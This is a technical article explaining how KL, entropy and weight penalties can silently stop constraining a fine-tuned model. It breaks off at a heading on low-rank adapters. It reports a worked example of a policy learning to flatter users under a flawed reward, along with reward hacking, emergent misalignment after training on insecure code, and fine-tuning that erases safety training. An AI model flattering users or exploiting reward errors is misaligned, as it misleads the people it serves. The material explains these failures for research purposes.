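# Why regularizers that depend on parameterization can silently stop constraining a model

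## What these penalties are meant to do

In machine learning, a regularizer, or penalty, is a term that developers add to a training objective to discourage some kind of change in a model. Developers often use one to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. They take a model that already behaves acceptably (the base model), train it on something new, and penalize departures from the starting point. The penalty may apply to changes in the model's weights (the numbers inside the network), to how spread out its outputs are, or to an estimate of how far its output probabilities have moved. All of these are proxies for behaviour, and many depend on how someone chose to write down the model or its outputs. Such a penalty can stay at ordinary values while the model loses the behaviour its designers wanted to keep.

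### Policies and fine-tuning

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, defines a policy as a function that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. Its simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heater on with probability 1 below 70°F and with probability 0 otherwise. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is a whole reply y, made of tokens (words or pieces of words). The probability of the reply, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

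Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has abilities, and a pretrained language model has many it could lose. Lambert contrasts this with classical reinforcement learning, where the policy starts out random. An untrained thermostat, for example, switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature, so it has no abilities to preserve. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its replies score well. In other methods, a program checks the answers and supplies the reward. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward and trains the model to imitate example replies.

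### The penalised objective

In RLHF the usual objective to maximise is

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E[r] is the average reward of replies sampled from the current policy π. The reference model π_ref is a fixed model, usually the base model. KL(π‖π_ref) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form, for which Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short proof:

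π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In *Lecture 10* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". It is the reference model's probability for each reply, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward and divided by Z(x), the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that for some prompt the base model gives a frank answer nine times in ten and a flattering one the tenth time, and that the reward model scores flattery 1 and frankness 0. With β = 1, the flattering answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, against 0.9 for the frank one. After rescaling, the model flatters 23% of the time. Other values of β give very different models:

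| β | Probability of flattery under π* | KL(π*‖π_ref), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

The reward is the same in every row. In the last row, the penalty still subtracts 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23 points, but flattering nearly every time gains 0.90 points, so it is still optimal.

### Entropy, KL divergence and invariance

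The nat, used in the table, is the unit of entropy and KL divergence when logarithms are natural. Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how spread out a single distribution is. A distribution with only one possible outcome has entropy 0, a fair coin has 0.69 nats, and the base model's nine-to-one split has 0.33. For continuous quantities such as a steering angle, the counterpart is differential entropy, which depends on the units used to measure the quantity.

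KL divergence compares two distributions, here the new policy π and the reference model π_ref. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π/π_ref) over outputs sampled from π. A value of one nat means that the new policy makes its own outputs about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The value is zero only when the two distributions agree. KL(π‖π_ref) grows large when the new policy favours outputs that were rare under the reference, while KL(π_ref‖π) grows large when the new policy drops outputs that were common under it. Practitioners often call KL divergence "KL distance", but as Lambert points out, it is not a true distance.

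A model's behavior can change without changing its entropy, even when its KL divergence from the reference model rises. If the two answers in the example swap probabilities, so that the model now flatters nine times in ten, its entropy is still 0.33 nats, but KL(π‖π_ref) rises from 0 to 1.76 nats.

A parameterization is a way of describing an object with numbers, and a quantity is invariant if it stays the same when the parameterization changes. Suppose further training raises the thermostat's threshold from 70°F to 79°F, and the penalty is the square of the change. The penalty is 81 in Fahrenheit but 25 in Celsius, where the change is 5 degrees. The heater comes on in the same rooms either way, so the penalty is not invariant even though the behaviour is. An engineer who switched the software to Celsius and left β alone would cut the penalty to less than a third without changing the thermostat's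 behaviour.

### Why developers want to keep the base behaviour

RLHF practitioners most often justify these penalties by saying that the reward is wrong in places. A reward model is fitted to a finite set of human comparisons, and during training the policy may come to favour replies that were rare or absent in that set. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) (no relation to Lambert's book of the same title) describes this problem as decision-making with a misspecified model. Typical results are repetitive, wordy or overwrought replies that score well but that people dislike. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) summarises work by Gao and colleagues, who fitted curves for how true quality falls with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Staying close to that policy therefore gives some protection, and a low β lets the policy exploit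 errors in the reward. But when β is high, the quality of the reference model limits the result, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains.

A penalty may be necessary even when the reward is perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that reward maximisation alone pushes a language model to put all its probability on the single best-scoring reply. They call this distribution collapse and cite signs of it in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They grant that there is a case for producing only the best reply in tasks like translation, but argue that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty and that the single most probable text is often a poor one.

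Korbak and colleagues also offer a Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty, in which it does more than limit how far the policy moves. Bayesian inference updates a prior distribution on evidence to get a posterior. Here π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), which means finding the trainable policy closest to that posterior. Fan calls π* a generalised Bayes update, since exp(r/β) is a score and need not be the probability of any data. This interpretation explains why a penalised model can stay fluent and varied, but it does not correct a bad reward, which enters the update as bad evidence. They acknowledge that it also does not yet explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in line with the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), and that it gives little help in choosing training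 settings.

Another concern is forgetting, in which fine-tuning damages abilities it wasn't meant to change. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate with absolute directions such as north and east, and were then tested with left and right. Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on that test from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning on the same task raised it to 91.8%, so the damage depends heavily on the training method.

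Fine-tuning on a small number of harmless examples can be enough to erase a model's safety training, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

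A KL penalty towards the original model can reduce emergent misalignment, but it can also stop the model from learning some harmless tasks. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on subtly harmful legal advice. Afterwards, 25.3% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 2.2% when they used the penalty. They also trained the model on arithmetic in which they had permuted the meanings of the operators. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, but with the penalty accuracy stayed at 0 to 1%, as before training. The penalty did no harm on question answering in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of. These scores come from single runs, but the gaps on legal advice and altered arithmetic are large.

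The KL penalty is still the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026, by Lambert's account, but recent recipes for models that use tools tend to leave it out. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and the recipe for Kimi K3 has no reference model at all. Lambert's own team found, for an agent called TMax, that a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward, and settled on no penalty (β = 0). Lambert's explanation is that rewards a program can verify are much harder to over-optimize than a reward model. This addresses the worry about reward errors but is less relevant to safety training, which such rewards do not usually score.

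### Silent failure

A penalty fails silently when its values look ordinary but it no longer limits the model's behaviour. Developers can easily miss this, whereas they quickly notice a penalty that is too strong because the model does not learn the task. Silent failure takes three forms, and each needs a different repair.

A model's behaviour can change without increasing the penalty. Similarly, a parent who limits screen time by checking the tablet's log will still see "one hour a day" after the child has switched to a phone. When the frank and flattering answers swapped probabilities, entropy stayed the same, so a penalty on lost entropy would be zero. Raising β does not help, since any multiple of zero is zero.

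The limit can also be too loose to constrain the model, as in the β = 0.1 row of the table. That failure would be visible in a log, where the distance would appear as 2.30 nats. It becomes hidden if developers periodically reset the reference model to the current model and measure distance from there. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this, each trained to its optimum, amount to dividing β by k. With β = 1 and ten rounds, the example ends at 99.96% flattery, 2.30 nats from the base model, but no round ends more than 0.12 nats from its own reference. The logged number no longer measures distance from the base model. Resetting can still help. In the paper's experiments, it gave a much higher true reward than a lower β did, which the argument about optima cannot explain.

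In the remaining form, the penalty has a value but no gradient. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes improve the objective, so a penalty affects the model only through its gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes a version of this problem in training code. The log-ratio log(π/π_ref), averaged over sampled replies, is a correct estimate of KL(π‖π_ref), and subtracting it from the reward works as intended. If a programmer puts the same quantity directly into the loss, its gradient averages to zero, and training proceeds as if β were 0, with some added noise. This may not be apparent from the training log. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 in which the KL divergence from the reference rises and then fluctuates, and he calls the shape of the curve healthy.

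Parameterization, taken broadly to include how people sample and measure outputs, enters a training run at four points:

- Weights. Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same policy, so a penalty on the weights can differ between models that behave identically.
- Units and outcome space. An action may be in metres or in feet, and the outcome space, the set of things that a distribution covers, may consist of token sequences, texts or final answers. One text can correspond to several token sequences, and one answer to a great many texts.
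- The sampler. Software that generates replies often reshapes the model's probabilities or cuts off unlikely tokens, and then the outputs come from a different distribution than the π in the formula.
- The estimator. Nobody can sum over all possible replies, so training code approximates the KL divergence from a sample. The formula it uses, and the place in the objective where the programmer puts it, determine both the number in the log and the gradient.

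## Which measures survive a change of coordinates

The thermostat's penalty dropped from 81 to 25 when an engineer rewrote the threshold in Celsius. The entropy of a continuous variable can also change with the choice of coordinates, but KL divergence stays the same. KL divergence depends on the ratio of two densities, and the change-of-variables formula multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. Entropy uses only one density, so the factor remains.

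### Differential entropy

Let U be the uniform distribution on [0, 1], with density 1, and let P have density 2x on the same interval, which puts more probability on larger values. The differential entropy of a density p is h(X) = −E[log p(X)], the average of −log p over outcomes drawn from p. It is 0 for U and ½ − log 2 = −0.193 nats for P. Differential entropy can be negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

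Now record each outcome as y = x². Anyone who has y can recover x by taking the square root, so these are the same outcomes under new names. For any smooth invertible map y = f(x), the probability in a small interval around x must equal the probability in the matching interval around y. If the interval around x has width dx, the one around y has width |f′(x)| dx, so the density falls wherever f stretches the line:

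p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Taking −log of both sides and averaging gives

h(Y) = h(X) + E[log|f′(X)|]

With several coordinates, the absolute determinant of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of f) takes the place of |f′|.

In the example, f′(x) = 2x, and the average of log 2x is −0.307 under U and 0.193 under P. Changing from x to y therefore lowers the entropy of U from 0 to −0.307 nats and raises that of P from −0.193 to 0. U is more spread out than P in x but less spread out in y. If training moves a policy from U to P, a penalty on lost entropy would be based on a loss of 0.193 nats if the engineers log x, and a gain of 0.307 nats if they log y.

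Claude Shannon pointed out this problem when he introduced the formula in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He wrote that continuous entropy is "relative to the coordinate system". It measures randomness against a standard that gives equal weight to every small volume element dx, so changing the coordinates changes the standard. Shannon still considered the concept just as important, because communication rates depend on the difference between two entropies, and a change of coordinates shifts both by the same amount.

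That remark holds only for differences in which the change of coordinates f shifts both entropies by the same amount. Shannon's two terms are the entropy of a signal and its average entropy once the receiver has learned something about it, so both change by the same average of log|f′|. The entropies of a policy before and after training generally shift by different amounts, unless f only changes the units, which makes |f′| constant. In the example, the difference h(U) − h(P) goes from 0.193 to −0.307.

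Other entropy formulas also depend on the coordinates. *The world according to Renyi* shows this for the Rényi entropies, a family that includes −log ∫p² dx. For P, this entropy is −0.288 in x and 0 in y.

### KL divergence

KL divergence averages the logarithm of a ratio of two densities. A change of coordinates divides both densities at a given outcome by the same |f′(x)|, which cancels:

log[ (p(x)/|f′(x)|) / (r(x)/|f′(x)|) ] = log[ p(x)/r(x) ]

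In x, the ratio of P's density to U's is 2x. In y, P has density 1 and U has density 1/(2√y), so the ratio is 2√y, which equals 2x because y = x². KL(P‖U) is 0.193 nats in both coordinate systems, and KL(U‖P) is 0.307 nats in both.

These divergences equal the entropies with their signs flipped. In x the flat distribution is U, and the entropy of P is −KL(P‖U). In y the flat distribution is P, and the entropy of U is −KL(U‖P). Differential entropy on the unit interval is therefore a negative KL divergence whose reference is the distribution that is flat in the chosen coordinates.

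The cancellation works only if both densities are in the same coordinates. *Remarks on Souriau's Geometric Thermodynamics for Weak Two-Dimensional Euler Flows* (2026) gives an exact statement for relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. If a transformation is applied to the distribution under study but not to the reference, the divergence keeps its value for every distribution only if the transformation would leave the reference unchanged. To see why, take the reference as the distribution under study. Its divergence from itself is zero, and if the value is still zero after the transformation, the transformed reference must equal the original.

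An invariant formula can still fail silently if a programmer breaks this rule. Suppose the new policy is P and the reference model is U, and the code converts P's density to y but leaves U's in x. The code then compares two flat densities and logs a KL divergence of 0, even though P and U differ.

### Why one distribution is not enough

No formula that uses only one density can remove entropy's dependence on coordinates, because a change of coordinates can turn any smooth positive density on an interval into the uniform density on [0, 1]. Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution of a density p, the probability of an outcome below x, and take y = F(x) as the new coordinate. The derivative of F is p, so the new density is p/p = 1. The cumulative distribution of P is x², which is why the map in the example made P uniform.

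Suppose a function I assigns each density a number that is the same in every coordinate system. Then I(p) = I(uniform) for every p, so I is constant. As a penalty, it would be the same for every policy, and its gradient would be zero.

(Strictly, the density of P is zero at x = 0, where the map x² also fails to have a smooth inverse. A single point carries no probability, so the integrals above are unaffected.)

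A theorem in Moser (1965), *On the volume elements on a manifold*, extends this argument to more dimensions. A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, such as the surface of a sphere. The theorem applies to manifolds that are connected and compact (roughly, in one piece and of finite extent). For any two smooth positive densities with the same total on such a manifold, there is a smooth map with a smooth inverse that turns one density into the other.

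The proof blends one density gradually into the other. At each moment, a flow carries probability from where the blend is losing it to where the blend is gaining it, and following the flow from start to finish gives the map. Moser's version covered spaces without edges, but many action spaces are boxes. *Moser's theorem on manifolds with corners* (Bruveris, Michor and colleagues, 2018) extended it to shapes such as cubes and simplices by keeping the flow tangent to every face, so that no point leaves the space. For spaces of infinite extent, *Diffeomorphisms and volume-preserving embeddings of noncompact manifolds* (Greene and Shiohama, 1979) showed that such a map exists exactly when the two densities have equal totals and the same behaviour at the ends.

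All this assumes that every smooth invertible map is allowed. If fewer are allowed, some functions of a single density stay the same. Shannon noted that rotations don't change differential entropy, since they preserve volume. In one dimension, changing units doesn't affect entropy minus the logarithm of the standard deviation. A developer who is sure that the outputs will only ever be rewritten in different units could use such a quantity, but it would change under y = x².

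*Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference* starts from a very general formula for the entropy of a density p and requires the entropy to be the same in every coordinate system. The resulting formula depends on p only through the ratio p(x)/m(x), where m is a second density that someone has to supply.

### Jaynes's correction and the choice of measure

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed such a second density in the 1960s. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he complained that the formula −∫p log p dx "is not the result of any derivation". Shannon had justified entropy for discrete outcomes and then replaced the sum with an integral. Jaynes instead started with n discrete points and let them become increasingly dense.

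Let m(x) be the limiting density of the points, so that an interval of width dx holds about n·m(x)·dx of them. Each point near x then has probability p(x)/(n·m(x)), and the ordinary discrete entropy approaches

log n − ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/m(x)] dx

The term log n grows without limit, but it is the same for every p, so Jaynes dropped it. The remaining integral, with its minus sign, is his corrected entropy. It is invariant because p and m transform in the same way. If m integrates to one, it equals −KL(p‖m).

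If the points are evenly spaced in x, then m is U, and the corrected entropies of U and P are 0 and −0.193. If the points are evenly spaced in y, then m is P, and the entropies are −0.307 and 0. These values are the same in both coordinates, so changing coordinates no longer reverses which distribution has the higher entropy, but the order still depends on the choice of m.

Jaynes admitted that choosing m is difficult when no obvious limiting process produces the continuous space, asking, "what determines the proper measure m(x)?" He proposed looking for transformations that turn the problem into an equivalent one and requiring m to respect them. Harold Jeffreys had already suggested m = 1/σ for a parameter σ known only to be positive, because the rule then takes the same form for σ and for any power of σ. Jaynes applied his method to location and scale parameters, rate constants, and repeated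 trials with an unknown chance of success. Those problems have clear symmetries, but it is hard to name the equivalent transformation for a distribution over English sentences, so the objection that someone must simply choose m still stands there.

Choosing m is easier for a developer who wants to preserve a base model's behaviour, because the base model's distribution, π_ref, is the natural standard. With m = π_ref, the corrected entropy becomes −KL(π‖π_ref). Jaynes showed that, for a given average of some function g, the distribution with the highest corrected entropy is m(x)·exp(λg(x))/Z. Substituting π_ref for m, the reward for g and 1/β for λ gives Lambert's reward-tilted reference. A plain entropy bonus also uses a standard, the uniform distribution in whatever coordinates the programmer used.

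### f-divergences and lost information

Since the ratio t = p/q at each outcome survives a change of coordinates, so does the average of any function of it. The f-divergences are averages of this kind:

D_f(P‖Q) = E_Q[f(p/q)]

Here f is a convex function (one that curves upwards or is straight) with f(1) = 0. It is unrelated to the coordinate map above. Ali and Silvey, Csiszár, and Morimoto introduced f-divergences independently in the 1960s, according to *On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications* (2019). They include KL divergence in both directions, the chi-squared divergence, and total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The table gives the values of these divergences for the running example, with Q = U.

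| Divergence | f(t) | Value in x and in y | Value if one records only whether x > ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖U) | t log t | 0.193 | 0.131 |
| KL(U‖P) | −log t | 0.307 | 0.144 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A measure that compares two distributions can still depend on the coordinates. The integral of the squared difference between the densities of P and U is 0.333 in x and infinite in y, because the Jacobian does not cancel. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must be moved, so it depends on how the outcomes are spaced.

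Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026) study another invariant family in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lₚ Correlation V_α*. Its members measure how strongly the weights a learning algorithm produces depend on its training sample, and one of them is twice a total variation distance. They prove that the whole family is unchanged when the weights are rewritten by a smooth invertible map, but add that such quantities can be hard to estimate directly in large models.

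The last column of the table illustrates the data-processing inequality. Applying the same operation to outcomes from both distributions, even a random operation, cannot increase an f-divergence. To prove this for merging two outcomes, suppose Q gives them probabilities q₁ and q₂, and the ratios are t₁ and t₂. Before the merger they contribute q₁f(t₁) + q₂f(t₂). Afterwards they contribute (q₁ + q₂)·f(t̄), where t̄ is the average of the two ratios weighted by q₁ and q₂. Because f is convex, f(t̄) is at most the average of f(t₁) and f(t₂) with the same weights, so the merger cannot increase the divergence.

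If f is strictly convex, equality holds only when t₁ = t₂. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) states that, in general, the divergence falls if and only if the operation merges outcomes with different ratios. An operation that merges only outcomes with equal ratios is a sufficient statistic. *Machine learning phase transitions* (2023) defines this to mean that once the operation's result is known, the remaining detail of the outcome has the same distribution under P and Q, so it doesn't help further to tell them apart.

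Total variation kept its value of 0.25 in the last column even though the ratio 2x varies within each half of the interval. Its f is linear on either side of t = 1, so merging outcomes whose ratios all lie on the same side of 1 doesn't change it. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) notes that a statistic is sufficient if it leaves the KL divergence unchanged, and that the same holds for many f-divergences but not all.

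By the data processing inequality, neither an invertible map nor its inverse can increase the divergence, so a change of coordinates leaves it unchanged. This proof doesn't require computing a Jacobian.

A map that cannot be undone may erase a change entirely. Suppose we record only z = |2x − 1|, which measures how far x lies from the middle of the interval. This merges x with 1 − x, whose densities under P are 2x and 2 − 2x and always average to 1. Both P and U become uniform in z, so every f-divergence between them is zero. A KL penalty on a summary of a model's outputs can therefore miss a large change. If the KL divergence over full replies is small, however, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the divergence over anything a program or a reader computes from those replies is no larger.

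### Discrete outcomes

The impossibility argument does not apply to discrete outcomes. Relabelling them only reorders the terms of −Σ p log p, so the entropy stays the same. No relabelling turns a nine-to-one split into an even one. Discrete entropy has a built-in base measure that counts each outcome once.

Entropy depends on what counts as one outcome. The base model gives frank answers 90% of the time and flattering answers 10% of the time, for an entropy of 0.33 nats. If the software begins to distinguish two equally likely spellings of the frank answer, the probabilities become 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the entropy rises to 0.95 nats, although users get the same answers as before. This increase of 0.62 nats is larger than the 0.37-nat increase that would result if the model flattered users half the time.

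Splitting an outcome does not change KL divergence if both models divide its probability in the same proportions, because each piece then has the same probability ratio as the whole. If the new policy always uses one spelling while the reference model still uses both, KL(π‖π_ref) is 0.62 nats, even though the new policy flatters as often as before. The change of spelling adds to the divergence just as a change of behaviour would. Invariance under relabelling does not determine whether it should, because that depends on the choice of outcome space.

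### Small changes and Čencov's theorem

Requiring invariance leaves a wide choice of f-divergences for large changes in a density but almost none for small changes, where f-divergences nearly agree up to a constant factor. For example, a tenth of the way from U to P, the density is 1 + 0.1(2x − 1). The KL divergence between this density and U is 0.0017 nats in either direction, and half the chi-squared divergence is also 0.0017. Between P and U, the KL divergence is 0.193 nats in one direction and 0.307 in the other, and half the chi-squared divergence is 0.167.

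Near zero, every f-divergence with a smooth, curved f is approximately a constant times

∫ a(x)²/p(x) dx

where a(x) is the small change in the density. This integral is the squared length of the change under the Fisher–Rao metric, a metric here being a rule that assigns lengths to small changes. For a model with weights θ, the same approximation is KL ≈ ½ δᵀG(θ)δ, where δ is a small change in the weights and G is the Fisher information matrix, as *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) explains. Rewriting the weights changes the entries of both δ and G, but the changes compensate and the length stays the same. A plain sum of squared weight changes has no such compensation.

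On finite outcome spaces, the Fisher metric is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that stays the same under all sufficient statistics. This is Čencov's theorem in its original form, which *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) summarises. Lengths can shrink under statistics that are not sufficient, as the data-processing inequality would suggest.

*Uniqueness of the Fisher-Rao metric on the space of smooth densities* (Bauer, Bruveris and Michor, 2014) proves a continuous version that requires invariance only under smooth changes of coordinates. The proof again uses Moser's construction, which gives a map carrying any density to one fixed density. An invariant metric is therefore determined everywhere by its value at the fixed density. Invariance under the maps that preserve that density then leaves only multiples of Fisher–Rao.

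The result holds on compact spaces without edges that have at least two dimensions. On a circle, the smooth maps that preserve the uniform density are essentially just rotations, which provide too little symmetry to exclude other metrics, including some that depend on how fast the change varies from point to point. The theorem also assumes that length comes from an inner product, as ordinary Euclidean length does. Without that assumption, Bauer, Le Brigant and colleagues (2023) construct a family of invariant alternatives in *The Lᵖ-Fisher-Rao metric and Amari-Cencov α-connections* by replacing the square of a/p with other powers.

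When a penalty keeps a policy very close to its reference model, choosing between KL(π‖π_ref), KL(π_ref‖π) and chi-squared therefore amounts to choosing β. Their differences matter once the policy has moved far from the reference. The theorem does not establish whether Fisher–Rao length corresponds to anything users care about.

### When a coordinate-dependent penalty still constrains

A penalty can depend on coordinates and still constrain a model. The thermostat's penalty is larger in Fahrenheit than in Celsius, but in both units it increases with the size of the change in behaviour. An engineer who switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius can restore the old strength by multiplying β by 3.24.

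The test is whether the penalty still separates one behaviour from another after training has found the cheapest way to write each one down. Let Ω(θ) be the penalty on a parameter setting θ. The representation cost R(b) of a behaviour b is the lowest value of Ω among all settings that produce b, or the value that such settings can approach if none attains it. If the task loss L depends only on behaviour, then

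min over θ of [L + βΩ(θ)] = min over b of [L(b) + βR(b)]

The penalty influences the best behaviour only through R, so it constrains the model whenever R varies with behaviour, even if the coordinates are awkward. If R is the same for every behaviour, the penalty doesn't constrain the model at any value of β.

In the running example, the same penalty can constrain the model or fail to, depending on what else training can adjust. Suppose a model draws a hidden number from a trainable density on [0, 1] and passes it through an invertible function g to get its output. The developers penalise any entropy that the hidden density loses relative to the uniform one. If they fix g so that the output equals the hidden number, the model can produce P only by making the hidden density 2x, which incurs a penalty of 0.193 nats. If training can also adjust g, the model can keep the hidden density uniform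 and output the square root of the hidden number, which also has density 2x, with no penalty. By the argument from cumulative distributions, a suitable g can produce any smooth positive density on the interval this way, so R is zero for all of them. Training has a similar freedom in networks where one layer's weights can grow while another's shrink.

The criterion describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. A run starts from one setting and takes small steps, so a penalty with a constant representation cost can still slow a model down for a while if the low-penalty settings are far away. The criterion also assumes that the code uses the penalty's true gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* describes a misplaced log-ratio that violates this assumption.

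A representation cost that varies across models may still be the same for the base behaviour and the behaviour developers want to prevent. For example, an entropy penalty has the same value for the base model and for a model in which the frank and flattering answers have swapped probabilities. Developers therefore need to compare the representation costs of those two particular behaviours.

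## Penalties on weights and internal activations

A network's weights are coordinates for the function it computes, and many different settings usually give the same function. The smallest example has one input x, one hidden unit and two weights:

f(x) = w₂·max(0, w₁x)

The model w₂ · max(0, w₁x) uses the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying w₁ by 10 makes the hidden unit's output ten times as large, and dividing w₂ by 10 cancels the change. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore give the same model output for every input. But ordinary weight decay penalises the squared norm w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first setting and 100.01 for the second.

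The squared norm still constrains the model. For a given product w₁w₂, the sum of squares is smallest when the two weights have equal size, and this minimum, the representation cost, is 2|w₁w₂|. The cost grows with the slope of the function, and rewriting the weights cannot lower it. However, the cost is lowest for a network that always outputs zero, so the penalty does little to preserve a base model.

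In larger networks, every ReLU unit has its own scaling factor. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random rescalings to trained networks with one hidden layer. The average change in output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can be rescaled in a similar way. Their attention heads, which move information between tokens, compute scores from the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so one matrix can grow while the other shrinks without changing the scores.

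Scaling is only one kind of symmetry. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections also leaves the function unchanged, as does inserting an invertible linear map and its inverse between two layers of a purely linear network. The full set of symmetries is unknown for most architectures, according to Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

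### Distance from the base weights

A developer who wants to preserve a base model can penalise the squared distance from its weights instead of from zero. This penalty is zero at the base model, but its strength depends on which weights represent that model. Suppose training would benefit from doubling the slope of f. From (1, 1), the smallest penalty for doing so is 0.34, reached by raising both weights to √2. From (10, 0.1), raising w₂ to 0.2 doubles the slope for a penalty of 0.01. The two base models behave identically, but with the same β, the constraint on the second is about 34 times weaker.

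The penalty can also be large when the function the model computes hasn't changed. Moving two weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) gives a penalty of 81.81, and swapping two hidden units usually gives a nonzero penalty too.

Engineers do rewrite models in this way. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, gives the example of quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. Some quantization tools first even out the weight ranges of adjacent layers without changing the function. A team that then fine-tuned the model with its old β would be applying a different constraint. Without such tools the problem may be small, since Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance the paired matrices in eight public models.

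### Weight decay before a normalization layer

Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. If a normalization layer follows a weight matrix W, doubling W does not change the layer's output, because the layer divides out the factor of two. For any function the network can compute, W can therefore be scaled down until its squared norm is arbitrarily close to zero without changing the function, so a penalty on that norm does not constrain the model.

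*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) shows that weight decay on a normalized layer's weights W changes the effective learning rate and doesn't constrain the layer's function. Doubling W halves the gradient, because a step of a given length now changes the direction of W half as much. The smaller step also acts on weights twice as large, so it turns them by only a quarter of the angle. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the effective learning rate is therefore η/‖W‖². If a developer adds weight decay to keep the layer from changing much, and it shrinks the norm from 10 to 1, the layer's function will instead change about a hundred times as fast.

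Van Laarhoven tested the argument on a small image classifier. Settings with the same effective learning rate had roughly the same test error, and the best learning rate was inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. When he reset the weights to norm 1 after each step, the decay coefficient had almost no effect unless it was large. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) attributed nearly all of weight decay's generalization benefit in such networks to its effect on the effective learning rate.

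The same account holds for much of current language-model training. Gradient steps on a scale-invariant matrix are perpendicular to it and so increase its norm, while weight decay reduces it. The norm settles where the two effects balance. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that under the common optimizer AdamW, with learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, the norm settles in proportion to √(η/λ). Each step then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ), so quadrupling the decay doubles the relative size of each step. In their experiments on LLaMA-style models, keeping ηλ fixed as the networks became wider let them reuse a learning rate tuned on a narrow network.

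Developers now tune weight decay with this in mind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) replaces the learning rate and decay coefficient with two other settings, the effective learning rate and the norm at which the weights settle. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) adds that overfitting is unlikely when training examples far outnumber weights, which removes the traditional reason for weight decay.

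Very strong weight decay eventually makes training visibly unstable. Multiplying scale-invariant weights by α multiplies the curvature of the loss by α⁻², so halving the weights quadruples the curvature. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature is too high for the learning rate. In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) found that stronger decay produced more frequent jumps in training loss in a transformer with 187 million weights. Small networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same pattern only when they used normalization.

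Penalizing distance from the base weights does constrain a normalized layer, but only up to a ceiling. The layer's output depends only on the direction of W, so training can set the length of W to bring it as close as possible to the base matrix W₀. If W turns by an angle φ of less than 90°, the smallest possible squared distance is ‖W₀‖² sin²φ. For larger angles, it is at most ‖W₀‖², because training can shrink W towards zero while keeping its new direction. If ‖W₀‖ = 1 and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the penalty need never exceed 0.1, whatever the layer learns.

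### Low-rank adapters and the nuclear norm

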